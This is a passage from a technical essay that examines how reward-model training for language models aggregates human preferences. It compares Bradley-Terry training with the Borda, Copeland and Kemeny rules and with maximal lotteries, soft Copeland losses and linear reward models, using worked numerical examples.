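By direct calculation, the older Borda bound, K², is tighter than the newer one, 2K, when β is below about 3.8, which means that users pick a worthless answer over a perfect one more than about 2% of the time.

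These results support the Borda count against rules that look only at first choices. Alipour and Goyal show that plurality's distortion can grow in proportion to the number of alternatives when there is little noise. But the bounds don't show whether the Borda count or the Copeland rule is better. They also depend on adding up utilities across people on a common scale, so someone who rejects such comparisons need not accept the bounds.

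The guarantee concerns the choice of a single best answer, but developers using RLHF usually limit how far training can move a language model from its starting behaviour. The model then has to choose among answers it was already likely to give, and the reward model may rank those badly. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which most comparisons involve an answer c that nearly everyone loves but the starting model almost never gives. The model must in effect choose between a, which most people like slightly, and b, which only a tiny minority values. Because a and b are rarely compared with each other, their scores depend on how each does against c. The few committed supporters of b can give it the better record against c, and training then shifts the model towards b.

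In cases like this, the distortion of RLHF grows exponentially with β, and it is unbounded when the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues find the same distortion for direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The distortion of Nash learning from human feedback, which adapts maximal lotteries to this setting, stays within the bound of K. The exponential result depends on developers comparing answers that the starting model seldom produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the compared answers come from the starting model.

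## The soft Copeland score and training loss

The Copeland rule gives a full point for any majority, however narrow. A smooth version of the rule lets a majority's value rise gradually with its size. It scores each alternative x by

S(x) = the sum of tanh(β(p(x,y) − ½)) over every other alternative y

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that passes through zero and levels off at −1 and 1. A narrow majority adds a little to x's score, a larger one adds more, up to one point, and a defeat subtracts as much as a win by the same margin would add. The parameter β sets the steepness of the curve and is unrelated to the noise parameter in the distortion bounds.

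When β is small, all the vote shares fall on the middle of the curve, which is almost straight. S(x) is then roughly β times x's Borda score per voter, minus a constant, so the ranking is the Borda ranking. When β is large, almost every victory counts as 1 and almost every defeat as −1, so S(x) is roughly x's victories minus its defeats, the version of the Copeland score that *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) uses.

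In the 100-voter profile, a beats b and c with 60% each, and b beats c with 90%. The scores are as follows:

| β | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.48 | b |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.50 | −1.43 | a |
| 50 | 2.00 | 0.00 | −2.00 | a |

By direct calculation, the winner changes from b to a when β is about 2.72.

### What the smooth score changes

The curve removes the jump at 50%. In the profile where 51 voters rank a, b, c and 49 rank b, c, a, moving two voters to the second group cuts a's wins minus losses from 2 to −2. At β = 5, a's soft score falls only from 0.10 to −0.10, and b has the highest soft score before and after the move.

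The drawback of the soft score is that it can fail to elect a Condorcet winner. In the same profile, before the two voters move, a is the Condorcet winner but wins under the soft score only if β is above about 34.7. For any choice of β, some large electorate has a Condorcet winner whose majorities are so narrow that the score elects another alternative. Choosing β therefore means deciding how much a narrow majority should count compared with a wide one, and the rankings don't determine that choice.

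A steeper curve also limits the effect of clones. In Nehring's example, nine slightly worse variants of *a* are enough to make *a* the Borda winner. Under the soft score it takes 86 variants at β = 5 and more than 3,400 at β = 10.

For every β, the score satisfies the Pareto condition and has no dictator, so by Arrow's theorem it must violate IIA. Nehring found that the Borda count never chooses y over x when the direct and indirect comparisons both favour x, and the soft Copeland score shares this virtue.

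*A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods for the partial label ranking* (2025) softens the Copeland rule differently. An alternative gets a full point only if its vote share exceeds 50% by more than a set margin, and closer contests earn each side half a point. With a margin of 10 percentage points, both of a's victories in the 100-voter profile become draws, and b wins by 1.5 points to 1. This version replaces the single jump in score at 50% with two smaller ones and produces more ties. The extra ties are an advantage in partial label ranking, where the correct output may itself contain ties.

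### The training loss

Developers who train a reward model often have only one or two judgments on each pair of answers, too few to estimate a vote share. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) applies the soft Copeland curve to the vote share that the reward model predicts. The paper starts from the finding that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers in Borda order, and proposes that developers choose a different loss if they want a different voting rule.

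Let d be the difference in reward, r(x) − r(y). The predicted share of x against y is q = σ(d/τ), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model and the temperature τ sets the scale on which differences count. The edge score of the pair is

s(d) = tanh(β(q − ½))

Each comparison adds −s(d) to the loss if x wins and s(d) if y wins. A quadratic penalty with weight λ discourages large differences in reward.

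Leaving the penalty aside, each comparison pushes the two rewards apart or together in proportion to the slope of the edge score:

(β/τ) × q(1 − q) × (1 − s(d)²)

The soft Copeland loss is steepest when the two rewards are equal, and its slope falls towards zero as they move apart in either direction. Once the model has ordered a pair correctly by a wide margin, further training on it changes little, which is reasonable. But a pair ordered wrongly by a wide margin also has almost no effect, whereas in Bradley-Terry training its gradient would be close to the maximum. The result of training with the soft Copeland loss can therefore depend on the initial rewards.

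An and colleagues support the loss with two theorems. The first is that, for a single pair, minimizing the average loss gives the higher reward to the alternative that the majority prefers. The second is that, as the smoothing disappears, each edge score approaches a plain win or defeat. They conclude that the loss is consistent with the Copeland rule. An and Du repeat this conclusion in their review of the field and suggest that developers could blend voting rules by adding their training losses together. There seems to be no published reply.

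Neither theorem proves that the trained rewards follow the Copeland order. The first applies to one pair at a time, but a model has to fit all pairs with one reward for each alternative. If majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, no set of rewards can agree with all three. The rewards must then override at least one majority. The loss determines which, and it does so according to the Kemeny rule, a voting rule named after the mathematician John Kemeny.

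### Kemeny rankings

The Kemeny ranking is the one that disagrees with the fewest individual pairwise preferences. A ranking's total disagreement is the number of voters who prefer the alternative it places lower, summed over all pairs. In the 100-voter profile, the ranking a, b, c disagrees with 40 voters on a and b, 40 on a and c, and 10 on b and c, for a total of 90. Putting b first raises the total to at least 110.

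A Condorcet winner always comes first in a Kemeny ranking. If it were ranked lower, moving it to the top would change its order only relative to alternatives that it beats by a majority, and each change would reduce the total number of pairwise disagreements with the voters. Peyton Young gave the rule a statistical justification. If there is a true ranking, and voters judge each pair independently with the same chance of being right, above one half, then the Kemeny ranking is the most likely to be the true one given the votes.

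The rule is hard to compute. Ten alternatives have more than 3.6 million possible rankings, and Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that finding the best ranking is NP-hard in general.

An and colleagues also propose a soft Kemeny loss. When x wins a comparison, the loss increases by 1 − q, the predicted share for the losing side. This amount is close to 0 when the model confidently predicts the correct order and close to 1 when it confidently predicts the wrong one. They prove that as τ falls to zero, the average loss approaches the rate of disagreement with the data, and that the limits of the best-fitting rewards give a Kemeny ranking, apart from tied rewards, if the model is flexible enough to represent one.

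If we add independent Gumbel noise to each alternative's reward and sort by the results, the chance that x ranks above y is exactly q. The average soft Kemeny loss is therefore the average disagreement of a ranking drawn this way, which cannot be lower than the disagreement of the best single ranking. The loss approaches that minimum as the rewards move further apart in Kemeny order.

Smoothing therefore also doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case, because a method that always found the lowest loss quickly would solve an NP-hard problem. Gradient descent can stop at a loss well above the minimum, because a pair whose rewards are in the wrong order by 10τ produces a gradient only about 1/5,500 as large as a pair with equal rewards.

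### What the soft Copeland loss optimises

The soft Copeland and soft Kemeny losses have nearly the same form. A comparison that x wins adds −tanh(d/2τ) to the soft Kemeny loss, up to a constant and a factor of two. The soft Copeland loss applies a second tanh, giving an edge score of tanh((β/2) × tanh(d/2τ)). For small β, the second tanh is almost linear, so the two losses are nearly proportional, apart from the penalty.

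For larger β the shape differs, but the limit is the same. Averaged over voters, a pair contributes −(2p(x,y) − 1) × s(d) to the soft Copeland loss. For a fixed set of rewards with no ties, every edge score s(d) approaches 1 or −1, up to a common factor, as the smoothing and the penalty vanish. If x has the higher reward, the pair then contributes −(2p(x,y) − 1), which equals 2(1 − p(x,y)) − 1, where 1 − p(x,y) is the share of voters who disagree with the model's order. The total is twice the sum of these shares minus the number of pairs, so the rewards with the lowest limiting loss are those that give a Kemeny ranking.

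A strong penalty leads to a different rule. When λ is large, all the differences in reward are small and the edge score is almost a straight line with some slope k. If developers sample all pairs equally often, each pair contributes about

−k(2p(x,y) − 1)d + Cd²

where C grows with λ. Setting the derivative for each alternative to zero gives rewards that are proportional to Borda scores, apart from a constant. The loss therefore has the Borda count at one end of its settings and Kemeny's rule at the other.

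Developers also cannot recover the Copeland order by computing a score after training. The sum of x's edge scores against every other alternative always rises with r(x), so ranking by this sum gives the same order as ranking by reward. Without the smoothing, the sum depends only on how many alternatives have lower rewards than x. The Copeland rule counts how many alternatives x beats in a majority vote, and one reward per alternative cannot represent those results when the majorities form a cycle.

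### An example with five alternatives

A five-way contest separates these rules. Each entry in the table gives the percentage of voters who prefer the row's alternative to the column's:

| | a | b | c | d | e | Borda score per voter | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 53 | 53 | 53 | 20 | 1.79 | 3 |
| b | 47 | – | 53 | 53 | 47 | 2.00 | 2 |
| c | 47 | 47 | – | 53 | 53 | 2.00 | 2 |
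| d | 47 | 47 | 47 | – | 53 | 1.94 | 1 |
| e | 80 | 53 | 47 | 47 | – | 2.27 | 2 |

A hundred voters with complete rankings can produce these shares. Sixty of them split evenly between the rankings e, a, b, c, d and d, c, b, e, a. These two rankings cancel out on every pair except e against a, because both place e above a.

The Copeland rule elects *a*, which has three narrow victories and one heavy defeat, while the Borda count elects *e* and puts *a* last. The Kemeny ranking is *e*, *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*. It overrides the 53% majorities for *c* and *d* over *e*, and the average voter disagrees with it on 4.55 of the ten pairs. The best ranking with *a* first has to override the 80% majority for *e* over *a*, and the average voter disagrees with it on 5.09 pairs.

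The soft Copeland score, applied to the vote shares, elects *a* once β is above about 18.3, as a smooth version of the Copeland rule should. Minimizing the soft Copeland loss never elects *a*, for any values of β, τ and λ. Suppose training gave *a* a reward higher than *e*'s by a gap *g*, and we swapped the two rewards. On the pair *a* and *e*, the swap lowers the average loss by 1.2 × s(*g*), because the vote is 80 to 20. The changes from comparisons with *b* cancel out. On the comparisons with *c* and *d*, the swap raises the loss by at most 0.48 × s(*g*), because those votes are only 53 to 47. The penalty stays the same as long as it treats all alternatives alike. The swap therefore always lowers the total loss, so the rewards that minimize it must rank *e* above *a*.

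### The experiments

An and colleagues tested the losses without a language model, using synthetic preferences over five, seven or nine alternatives. Their reward model was a list with one number for each alternative, so any difference in results comes from the loss. They generated four kinds of vote shares (transitive, sharply transitive, nearly tied and cyclic), drew random labels from them, and trained with the Bradley-Terry, soft Copeland and soft Kemeny losses at a range of settings. They then checked whether the top-ranked alternative was the Copeland winner and how far the whole order was from a Kemeny ranking. A second experiment mixed several hidden contexts, each with its own utilities, in varying proportions.

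The soft Copeland loss identified the Copeland winner when the majorities were stable but was less reliable near ties. In the hidden-context experiment, it usually selected the Condorcet winner when there was one, while the soft Kemeny loss always did.

These results would also be expected if the soft Copeland loss approximated Kemeny's rule. The Copeland and Kemeny rules both elect the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, so those cases can't distinguish them. A test would need profiles like the five-way contest, where there is a single Copeland winner and it differs from the Kemeny winner. Symmetrical cycles would not help, because every alternative has the same number of victories and is therefore a Copeland winner.

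An and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry training stayed far from the Kemeny ranking in all four settings, including the transitive ones, where the gap is hard to explain by the choice of voting rule. Transitive preferences are usually generated by making each vote share rise with the difference in utility between the two alternatives. An alternative with higher utility then does better against every rival, so the Borda, Copeland and Kemeny rankings are identical. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) makes the related point that when preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model, the answer with the highest reward is the Condorcet winner. If the vote shares were generated in the usual way, the gap in the transitive settings must reflect sampling noise or incomplete training.

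An and colleagues acknowledge that they studied idealised objectives in controlled settings. They did not examine small samples, poorly specified models or the later stage of RLHF in which the reward model is used to train a language model.

### Labelling each pair by its majority

A developer can train a reward model to rank alternatives in Copeland order by changing the labels and keeping the Bradley-Terry loss. The developer replaces each vote share with 1 if a majority prefers x to y, 0 if a majority prefers y, and ½ for a tie, then fits a Bradley-Terry model to these shares, weighting every pair equally and adding a small penalty on the scores. As the previous section showed, the fitted scores put alternatives in order of their total shares, which after relabelling are their Copeland scores.

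The penalty is needed because a Condorcet winner now wins every comparison. In the 100-voter profile with λ = 0.1, the fitted scores are about 1.76 for a, 0 for b and −1.76 for c. In the five-way contest, a comes first, d comes last, and b, c and e get exactly equal scores in between.

The method also gives a workable version of the soft Copeland rule. If each pair is relabeled as ½ + ½ tanh(β(p(x,y) − ½)), the totals follow the soft Copeland scores, and so do the fitted rewards. Unlike the soft Copeland loss, this method applies the tanh curve to the voters' shares before the model fits a compromise between them.

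*Rank Aggregation* (2015) uses the same equivalence between Borda and Copeland scores on majority results to prove that sorting by Copeland score produces at most 11 times as many disagreements as a Kemeny ranking. In the five-way contest, the gap is small. If we break the Copeland tie in the order e, b, c, the average voter disagrees with the ranking on 5.15 pairs, 13% more than the minimum.

Majority labels require far more data than developers normally collect. If 53% of people prefer one option in a pair, developers would need about 750 judgments on that pair to reduce the chance of mislabelling it to 5%. They could instead train a model to predict vote shares and round its predictions, but small errors near 50% would then flip the labels.

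When each pair has only one judgment, relabelling changes nothing, because that judgment is already the majority label. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities and chooses the Condorcet winner when a single evaluator labels each pair. This is true of the labels in the data set, but they may not reflect the population's preferences well. If a different randomly chosen voter labels each pair in the 100-voter profile, a and b each have a 36% chance of winning both their comparisons, and there is a 24% chance that the three labels form a cycle.

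The difference between one judgment and many also helps explain some confusing terminology. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) uses "the Copeland method" for counting all the comparisons an alternative wins. When each pair appears many times, this count reflects the size of each majority, and the paper describes it as a special case of the Borda count. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes training a reward model as similar to computing Copeland winners, but when judgments from many people are pooled, it is closer to computing Borda winners.

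### Maximal lotteries

*A Minimaximalist Approach* handles the Copeland rule's frequent ties by choosing at random, with probabilities set by the maximal lottery, a rule that Germain Kreweras described in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed in 1984. The rule is based on a game in which two players each name an alternative, and the player who names x against y receives the margin p(x,y) − p(y,x). A maximal lottery is a way of randomising that does not lose on average against any reply. One always exists and, unlike a Kemeny ranking, can be computed efficiently by linear programming.

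The lottery gives a Condorcet winner all the probability, so in the 100-voter profile it always picks a. In the three-voter cycle, each alternative gets one third. In the five-way contest, b, c and e get one third each, and a and d get nothing. The Copeland winner, a, is never chosen because e beats a so heavily that, on average, 58% of voters prefer the lottery's pick to a.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* presents the rule as the only one that satisfies Arrow's main conditions when choices can be random, a result that Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt proved in 2020. Their theorem does not contradict Arrow's, because voters and the group compare lotteries, and the group's preferences over single alternatives can still form a cycle. IIA holds in the sense that the choice from a set of alternatives depends only on preferences within that set. The probabilities for a and b in a larger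 contest can still change when voters move c. In the three-voter cycle, a and b have equal chances, but if everyone moves c to the bottom, a wins outright even though the votes between a and b are unchanged.

Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards such a lottery. *Jackpot!* proves that it matches the lottery exactly if indifference is counted as half a vote for each side. If indifferent annotators choose at random, their recorded choices have the same effect.

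*Jackpot!* also tested self-play preference optimisation, an algorithm from *A Minimaximalist Approach*, in the experiments where a third option reversed standard RLHF's choice. The language model generates several answers to a prompt, and each answer's reward is the average share of voters who prefer it to the others. This is the same weighted Borda score that uneven sampling produces, but the weights change as the model learns. In the 100-voter profile, a model that starts with equal probabilities gives b the highest reward, about 0.60 against 0.57 for a. But c gets the lowest reward, so the model produces it less and less often. Once c's share falls below a quarter, a overtakes b. With the standard reward model, c's influence is fixed by the composition of the training data.

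The experiments started from three copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. One was trained as a reward model, the second was trained against it with standard RLHF, and the third was trained by self-play. The prompt asked for a favourite colour. Each data set contained 2,048 comparisons drawn from an artificial population.

| Population | Standard RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
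| Two voters rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| The same voters, with red and blue only | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| Three voters whose rankings form a cycle | Green, always | Each colour about 33% of the time |

In the first population, three of the five voters put blue first, but the Borda scores are 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green. Standard RLHF chose red, matching the Borda count, and self-play chose blue, matching the majority. The Copeland and Kemeny rules would also choose blue, so this experiment supports Condorcet's principle over the Borda count but does not specifically support lotteries. In the cycle, all three colours tie under the Borda count, and *Jackpot!* attributes RLHF's choice of green to chance in training.

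These experiments confirm the theory in a very small setting. Self-play training took the vote share for each pair of colours from a table made from the data, which is impossible when the alternatives are all the answers a language model could write. The self-play model also trained for 30 passes, against four for the RLHF model, and a tenth of each training batch was colours drawn at random so that all three kept appearing. Neither method included a penalty for moving away from the original model, although developers normally use one.

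*Jackpot!* concedes that one answer is unlikely to beat every other possible text by a majority. It argues that a model would do well enough by staying within the Smith set, whose members each beat every answer outside it. Acceptable summaries of the French Revolution might form such a set. No experiment tested whether a trained model stays inside one.

The lottery also offers limited variety, because it randomises only when there is no Condorcet winner or when some votes are exactly tied. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* notes that Nash learning, like standard RLHF, tends to collapse onto one answer. In the first colour experiment, two of the five voters prefer red, but the result is blue almost every time, as it would be if all five had put blue first.

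## Linear reward models and the leximax Copeland rule

The Borda result for Bradley-Terry training assumes that any answer can get any score, but a real reward model must compute scores from features of the text. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study a simple model with this restriction. They show that standard training can rank one answer above another even when every voter prefers the second, and they adapt the Copeland rule to prevent this.

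### Rankings that a linear reward cannot produce

Ge and colleagues represent each answer as a list of numbers called its feature vector. A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. A reward model has this form when a fixed language model turns text into features and training changes only the weights of a final layer. Each voter also ranks answers by a linear reward, but with their own weights. Ge and colleagues call the problem of combining such rankings into one linear reward "linear social choice".

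A ranking is feasible if some choice of weights produces it. If three answers have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2, a positive weight ranks them in one order and a negative weight in the reverse order. The other four rankings are not feasible. With two features, ten answers have at most 90 feasible rankings out of more than 3.6 million. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, show that every ranking is feasible when the number of answers is at most one more than the number of features, except for special alignments of the feature vectors. Two features are therefore enough to make every ranking feasible in the 100-voter profile, but developers usually compare many more answers than they have features.

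Under a linear reward model, even a Condorcet winner may be unable to rank first. In an example from Ge and colleagues, three voters each have a different favourite and all rank the same answer, a*, second. So a* beats each favourite by two votes to one and beats the remaining answers unanimously. But its feature vector is a weighted average of the others', so its reward is the same weighted average of their rewards and cannot be the highest.

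Ge and colleagues therefore adapt their second condition, pairwise majority consistency, to linear rewards. If majority comparisons produce a complete ranking and a linear reward can represent it, the rule must return that ranking. Bradley-Terry training fails this condition even when rewards are unrestricted, because it puts b first in the 100-voter profile although the majority ranking is a, b, c. By contrast, the linear restriction causes it to violate the Pareto condition.

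### How training can reverse a unanimous preference

Ge and colleagues prove that fitting a linear reward with a convex loss can violate both conditions. Their theorem covers every nontrivial convex loss that never falls as the losing answer's reward rises relative to the winner's, including the Bradley-Terry loss and the hinge loss used in some classifiers. The proof uses six answers and two groups of voters. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that it contains an incorrect weight vector, but the theorem still holds once this is corrected.

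Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with one voter and three answers, a, b and c, whose feature vectors are (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01). A voter with weights 0.5 and 1 values them at 0.5, 0 and 0.005, so ranks them a, c, b. The squares of the model's two weights must add up to 1. By direct calculation, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the weights are close to 1 and 0. The model then gives c a reward of about −0.01 and ranks it below b, although the voter prefers c.

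Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on the weights to a budget. Ranking c above b would require the second weight to exceed the first, which would reduce a's lead over b from 1 to at most 0.71. Keeping a well ahead of b and c improves the fit more than correcting the tiny gap between them. Without the limit, scaling up the voter's own weights would fit all three comparisons as closely as desired.

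The problem can arise even if developers don't impose such a limit. When voters disagree about a pair, a large reward difference in either direction increases the loss on some of their votes. Enough of these disagreements keep all the weights small, just as a budget would.

This can happen with two groups of voters. Suppose four answers, P, Q, R and S, have scores for helpfulness and safety. Sixty voters rank them by helpfulness alone, as S, R, Q, P, and 40 rank them by safety alone, as Q, P, R, S. All 100 voters therefore prefer Q to P.

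| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Borda score per voter | Fitted linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 90 | 0.8 | 0.00 |
| Q | 1 | 100 | 1.8 | −0.02 |
| R | 5 | 10 | 1.6 | 0.19 |
| S | 100 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.48 |

By calculation, Bradley-Terry training with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives each point of helpfulness a weight of about 0.0027 and each point of safety a weight of about −0.0022. The negative weight helps the model fit the 60% majority for R over P, because R is only 5 points more helpful than P but 80 points less safe. Q then loses more for being ten points safer than P than it gains for being one point more helpful. The model therefore ranks the answers S, R, P, Q, although weighting helpfulness alone would give the majority ranking, S, R, Q, P.

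The Borda count satisfies the Pareto condition, and in this example it puts Q one point ahead of P. The linear model ranks P slightly higher, which does not contradict the theorem. Unrestricted rewards follow the Borda order because each answer's predicted wins match its wins in the data. A linear model with two features has only two weights to adjust, so fitting it ensures only that, for each feature, the errors in the predicted wins, multiplied by the answers' feature values, add up to zero. Individual predictions can still be far off. Q wins 1.8 comparisons per voter and P wins 0.8, but the model predicts about 1.32 for Q and 1.34 for P.

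A linear reward model can produce the Borda order here. Weighting a point of helpfulness 20 times as heavily as a point of safety gives the ranking S, Q, R, P, which is the Borda order with the tie between Q and S broken. Training does not choose these weights because the loss depends on the sizes of the reward differences as well as their order.

### Majority results alone are not enough

One remedy is to penalise the model only when it disagrees with a majority, much like the majority relabelling in the previous section. Ge and colleagues show that this restores pairwise majority consistency for essentially any nondecreasing loss. However, no linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority can guarantee the Pareto condition.

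The proof by Ge and colleagues uses five voters and nine answers with four features. One answer, c*, beats all the others by a majority, but no linear reward can put it first, so the rule must rank some other answer first. For every answer the rule could rank first, they construct five ballots that produce the same majority results and in which every voter prefers c* to that answer. The rule gives the same ranking for each of these sets of ballots, so it must violate the Pareto condition on one of them.

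The ordinary Copeland rule avoids this problem because it can always put c* first. In the linear setting, a rule also requires information about which preferences are unanimous.

### The leximax Copeland rule

Ge and colleagues call their solution "leximax Copeland subject to PO", where PO stands for Pareto optimality, their name for the Pareto condition. The rule works as follows:

1. Find the Copeland scores and list every pair on which all voters agree.
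2. Go through the answers from the highest Copeland score down. Put in first place the first answer for which some linear reward can rank it there while respecting every unanimous preference.
3. Keep that choice fixed and fill second place in the same way, then continue until the ranking is complete.

Each test is a linear program, a problem of satisfying linear inequalities that standard software can solve efficiently. The weights must make r(x) at least r(y) + 1 whenever x has to rank above y. Any positive number would work in place of 1, because multiplying all the weights by a positive constant scales every gap by that constant.

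In the four-answer example, the Copeland scores are 3 for S, 2 for R, 1 for Q and 0 for P. That ranking is feasible, so the rule returns it. In the example where no linear reward can put a* first, the rule gives first place to the answer with the second-highest Copeland score, which is the first voter's favourite. It then puts a* second, and the remaining places also follow the first voter's ranking. Two of the three voters prefer a* to the winner, but the same would be true if either of the other voters' favourites won.

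The rule has four guarantees. It satisfies the Pareto condition by construction, and pairwise majority consistency because it returns the Copeland ranking whenever that is feasible. An answer that a majority of voters rank first always wins, because it has the highest Copeland score and a linear reward can put it first without overriding a unanimous preference, as in any of those voters' own rankings. Finally, moving the winner up on some ballots cannot make it lose, since this neither raises a rival's score nor creates a unanimous preference against the winner.

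With m answers, the rule requires solving at most m(m + 1)/2 linear programs, or 5,050 for 100 answers. It needs the direction of every majority and a list of the unanimous pairs, but not complete rankings. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these inputs from samples. That would take many samples when majorities are close, and a pair that is unanimous in a sample may not be unanimous in the whole population.

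The leximax Copeland rule lacks separability, which requires that if two groups separately produce the same ranking, they also produce it together. The ordinary Copeland rule fails this condition too. Ge and colleagues considered a linear version of Kemeny's rule, which chooses the feasible ranking with the fewest disagreements. It satisfies separability and pairwise majority consistency but violates the Pareto condition, which requires respecting unanimous preferences. Adding that requirement makes the rule lose separability.

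In the limit without smoothing or a penalty, the soft Copeland loss selects a Kemeny ranking. By the linear Kemeny result, a linear model trained in that limit can therefore also reverse a unanimous preference. The theorem about convex losses does not cover this case because the soft Copeland loss is not convex.

### More flexible rewards

Hollender and Kraiczy show that using a more flexible model does not remove the problem if the model's size is fixed in advance. For polynomials of any fixed degree k, they construct examples in which Bradley-Terry training violates both the Pareto condition and pairwise majority consistency. Their construction uses two features, three voters and k(k + 1) + 2 answers. That means four answers for a linear reward, eight for a quadratic and 112 for a polynomial of degree ten.

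Two of the voters care only about the first feature and one only about the second. Each prefers more of that feature, but the best-fitting reward near the disputed pair falls as either feature rises. Hollender and Kraiczy arrange the other answers so that this reward is the unique best fit to the votes on them. They then add a near-copy of one answer with slightly more of both features. All three voters prefer the copy, but the model ranks it lower.

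A similar construction works for neural networks with bounded weights and one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more. Direct calculation shows that it uses 27 answers for a width of two and 1,683 for a width of ten. The result for networks covers only the Pareto condition. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

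These results depend on whether the answers or the reward model is fixed first. If the answers are fixed first, a polynomial of high enough degree can give them any rewards, and the Borda result applies again. The failures arise when the model is fixed first and the answers are then chosen to exploit its limits. These worst cases do not show how often training reverses unanimous preferences in practice.

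### Choosing the comparisons

Developers also choose which answers people compare. A linear voter's preference between two answers depends only on the direction of the difference between their feature vectors. The length of that difference affects how strongly the comparison influences training.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the Pareto condition holds for linear rewards if comparisons cover every direction equally, all the differences have the same length, and there are at least two voters with different directions of preference. The result covers the Bradley-Terry loss and many other convex losses, and it applies even to pairs of answers that no one compared.

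With such uniform data, a voter's contribution to the loss depends only on the size of the model's weights and the angle between the model's direction and the voter's. If the model reverses a unanimous preference, some rotation brings its weights closer to every voter's direction. This lowers each voter's contribution to the loss, so the original weights could not have been the best fit.

Developers can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference before training. In the four-answer example, the difference between P and Q has a length of about 10, while the other five have lengths between 80 and 141. By direct calculation, rescaling them all to the same length gives both features positive weights and changes the ranking to S, Q, P, R. Q is now above P, even though the directions are still uneven. But the model ranks R below both P and Q, despite 60% majorities for R over each,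 so pairwise majority consistency still fails.

Covering every direction is harder and may require new comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that uniform directions are not enough if the lengths vary, and that pairwise majority consistency can fail even with ideal data. They question whether pairwise majority consistency is desirable here. If voters fall into two groups, it requires the model to match the larger group's preferences completely, and to switch to the other group's as soon as the balance passes 50%. Soft Copeland scoring smooths out this kind of jump, and a compromise between the groups may be better.

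### Reducing violations in real data

Nasipuri and colleagues do not assume that voters' rankings are linear. Without that assumption, there may be no linear reward that satisfies every unanimous preference, in which case leximax Copeland returns nothing. Their method lets each answer's reward depart from the linear model by an amount called its slack. A single linear program minimises the total slack while respecting every unanimous preference and the majority preferences that remain after some are removed to break cycles.

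Slack can satisfy the conditions for the answers in the data, but a new answer has no slack value. The developer must then use the linear part alone, which may still violate some preferences. A second program also penalises these violations, but only approximately, because an exact count would make the problem much harder to solve.

Nasipuri and colleagues tested both programs on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that writes statements to help groups find common ground. In each of 2,710 small elections, five people ranked four statements. The main test repeatedly sampled 500 elections, with 2,000 statements in total, and represented each statement by 768 features. The table gives the average percentage of preferences that each linear reward reversed:

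| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Minimise slack and violations | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |

The second program's overall violation rate is 16.12 percentage points lower than Bradley-Terry's. But the researchers measured violations on the training preferences, and a model with 768 weights has considerable room to fit about 3,000 pairs, so the results do not show how well the method would rank new statements. The researchers also limited Bradley-Terry training to 100 iterations and kept each weight between −1 and 1, which may explain part of the gap.

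The second program's advantage over Bradley-Terry shrinks with fewer features. For 500 elections and 150 features, it reversed 23.48% of all preferences, compared with 25.71% for Bradley-Terry. But Bradley-Terry reversed fewer unanimous preferences in five of the eight tests with reduced features, including all four with 500 elections. With 500 features, for example, it reversed 3.34% of them, compared with 5.07% for the second program. One likely reason is that the Bradley-Terry loss gives a five-to-nothing vote more influence than a three-to-two vote, while the linear programs require the same margin for both.

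### Are unanimous preferences common enough to matter?

The Pareto condition has no effect unless everyone agrees on some pair, and Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that such agreement becomes less likely with more raters. The percentages in the Habermas Machine test imply that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous, but each pair had only five voters. If each person independently prefers the better answer 95% of the time, five people will all choose it 77% of the time, but 100 people will do so only 0.6% of the time. The 100-voter profile has no unanimous pair, although 90 voters prefer b to c. In a large, noisy data set, a rule could therefore satisfy the Pareto condition and still rank a pair against the preference of nearly every voter.

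Hollender and Kraiczy reply that the voters need not be people. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a written set of principles guides comparisons between answers, and each principle can count as a voter. If the voters are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, one answer may well be better on all three, and a reward model that ranks it lower is clearly wrong. The linear assumption is also more plausible here, because some research suggests that language models represent certain concepts approximately as directions in their feature space.

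This reply is a good argument for the Pareto condition but a weaker one for majority rule. If an answer is slightly more helpful and slightly more honest than another but much more harmful, it ranks higher on two of the three principles, yet few developers would want to choose between the answers on that basis. The leximax Copeland rule would count the two small advantages as a majority, so its protection of unanimous preferences is more useful here than its Copeland scores.

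When developers have separate labels for each principle, they can satisfy the Pareto condition more simply by fitting one linear reward to each principle and adding the rewards with positive weights. If every reward is higher for one answer than for another, the weighted sum is too. The developers then have to choose the weights openly, instead of letting the mix of comparisons in the training data determine the balance between principles.

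## Ranking answers with language models as judges

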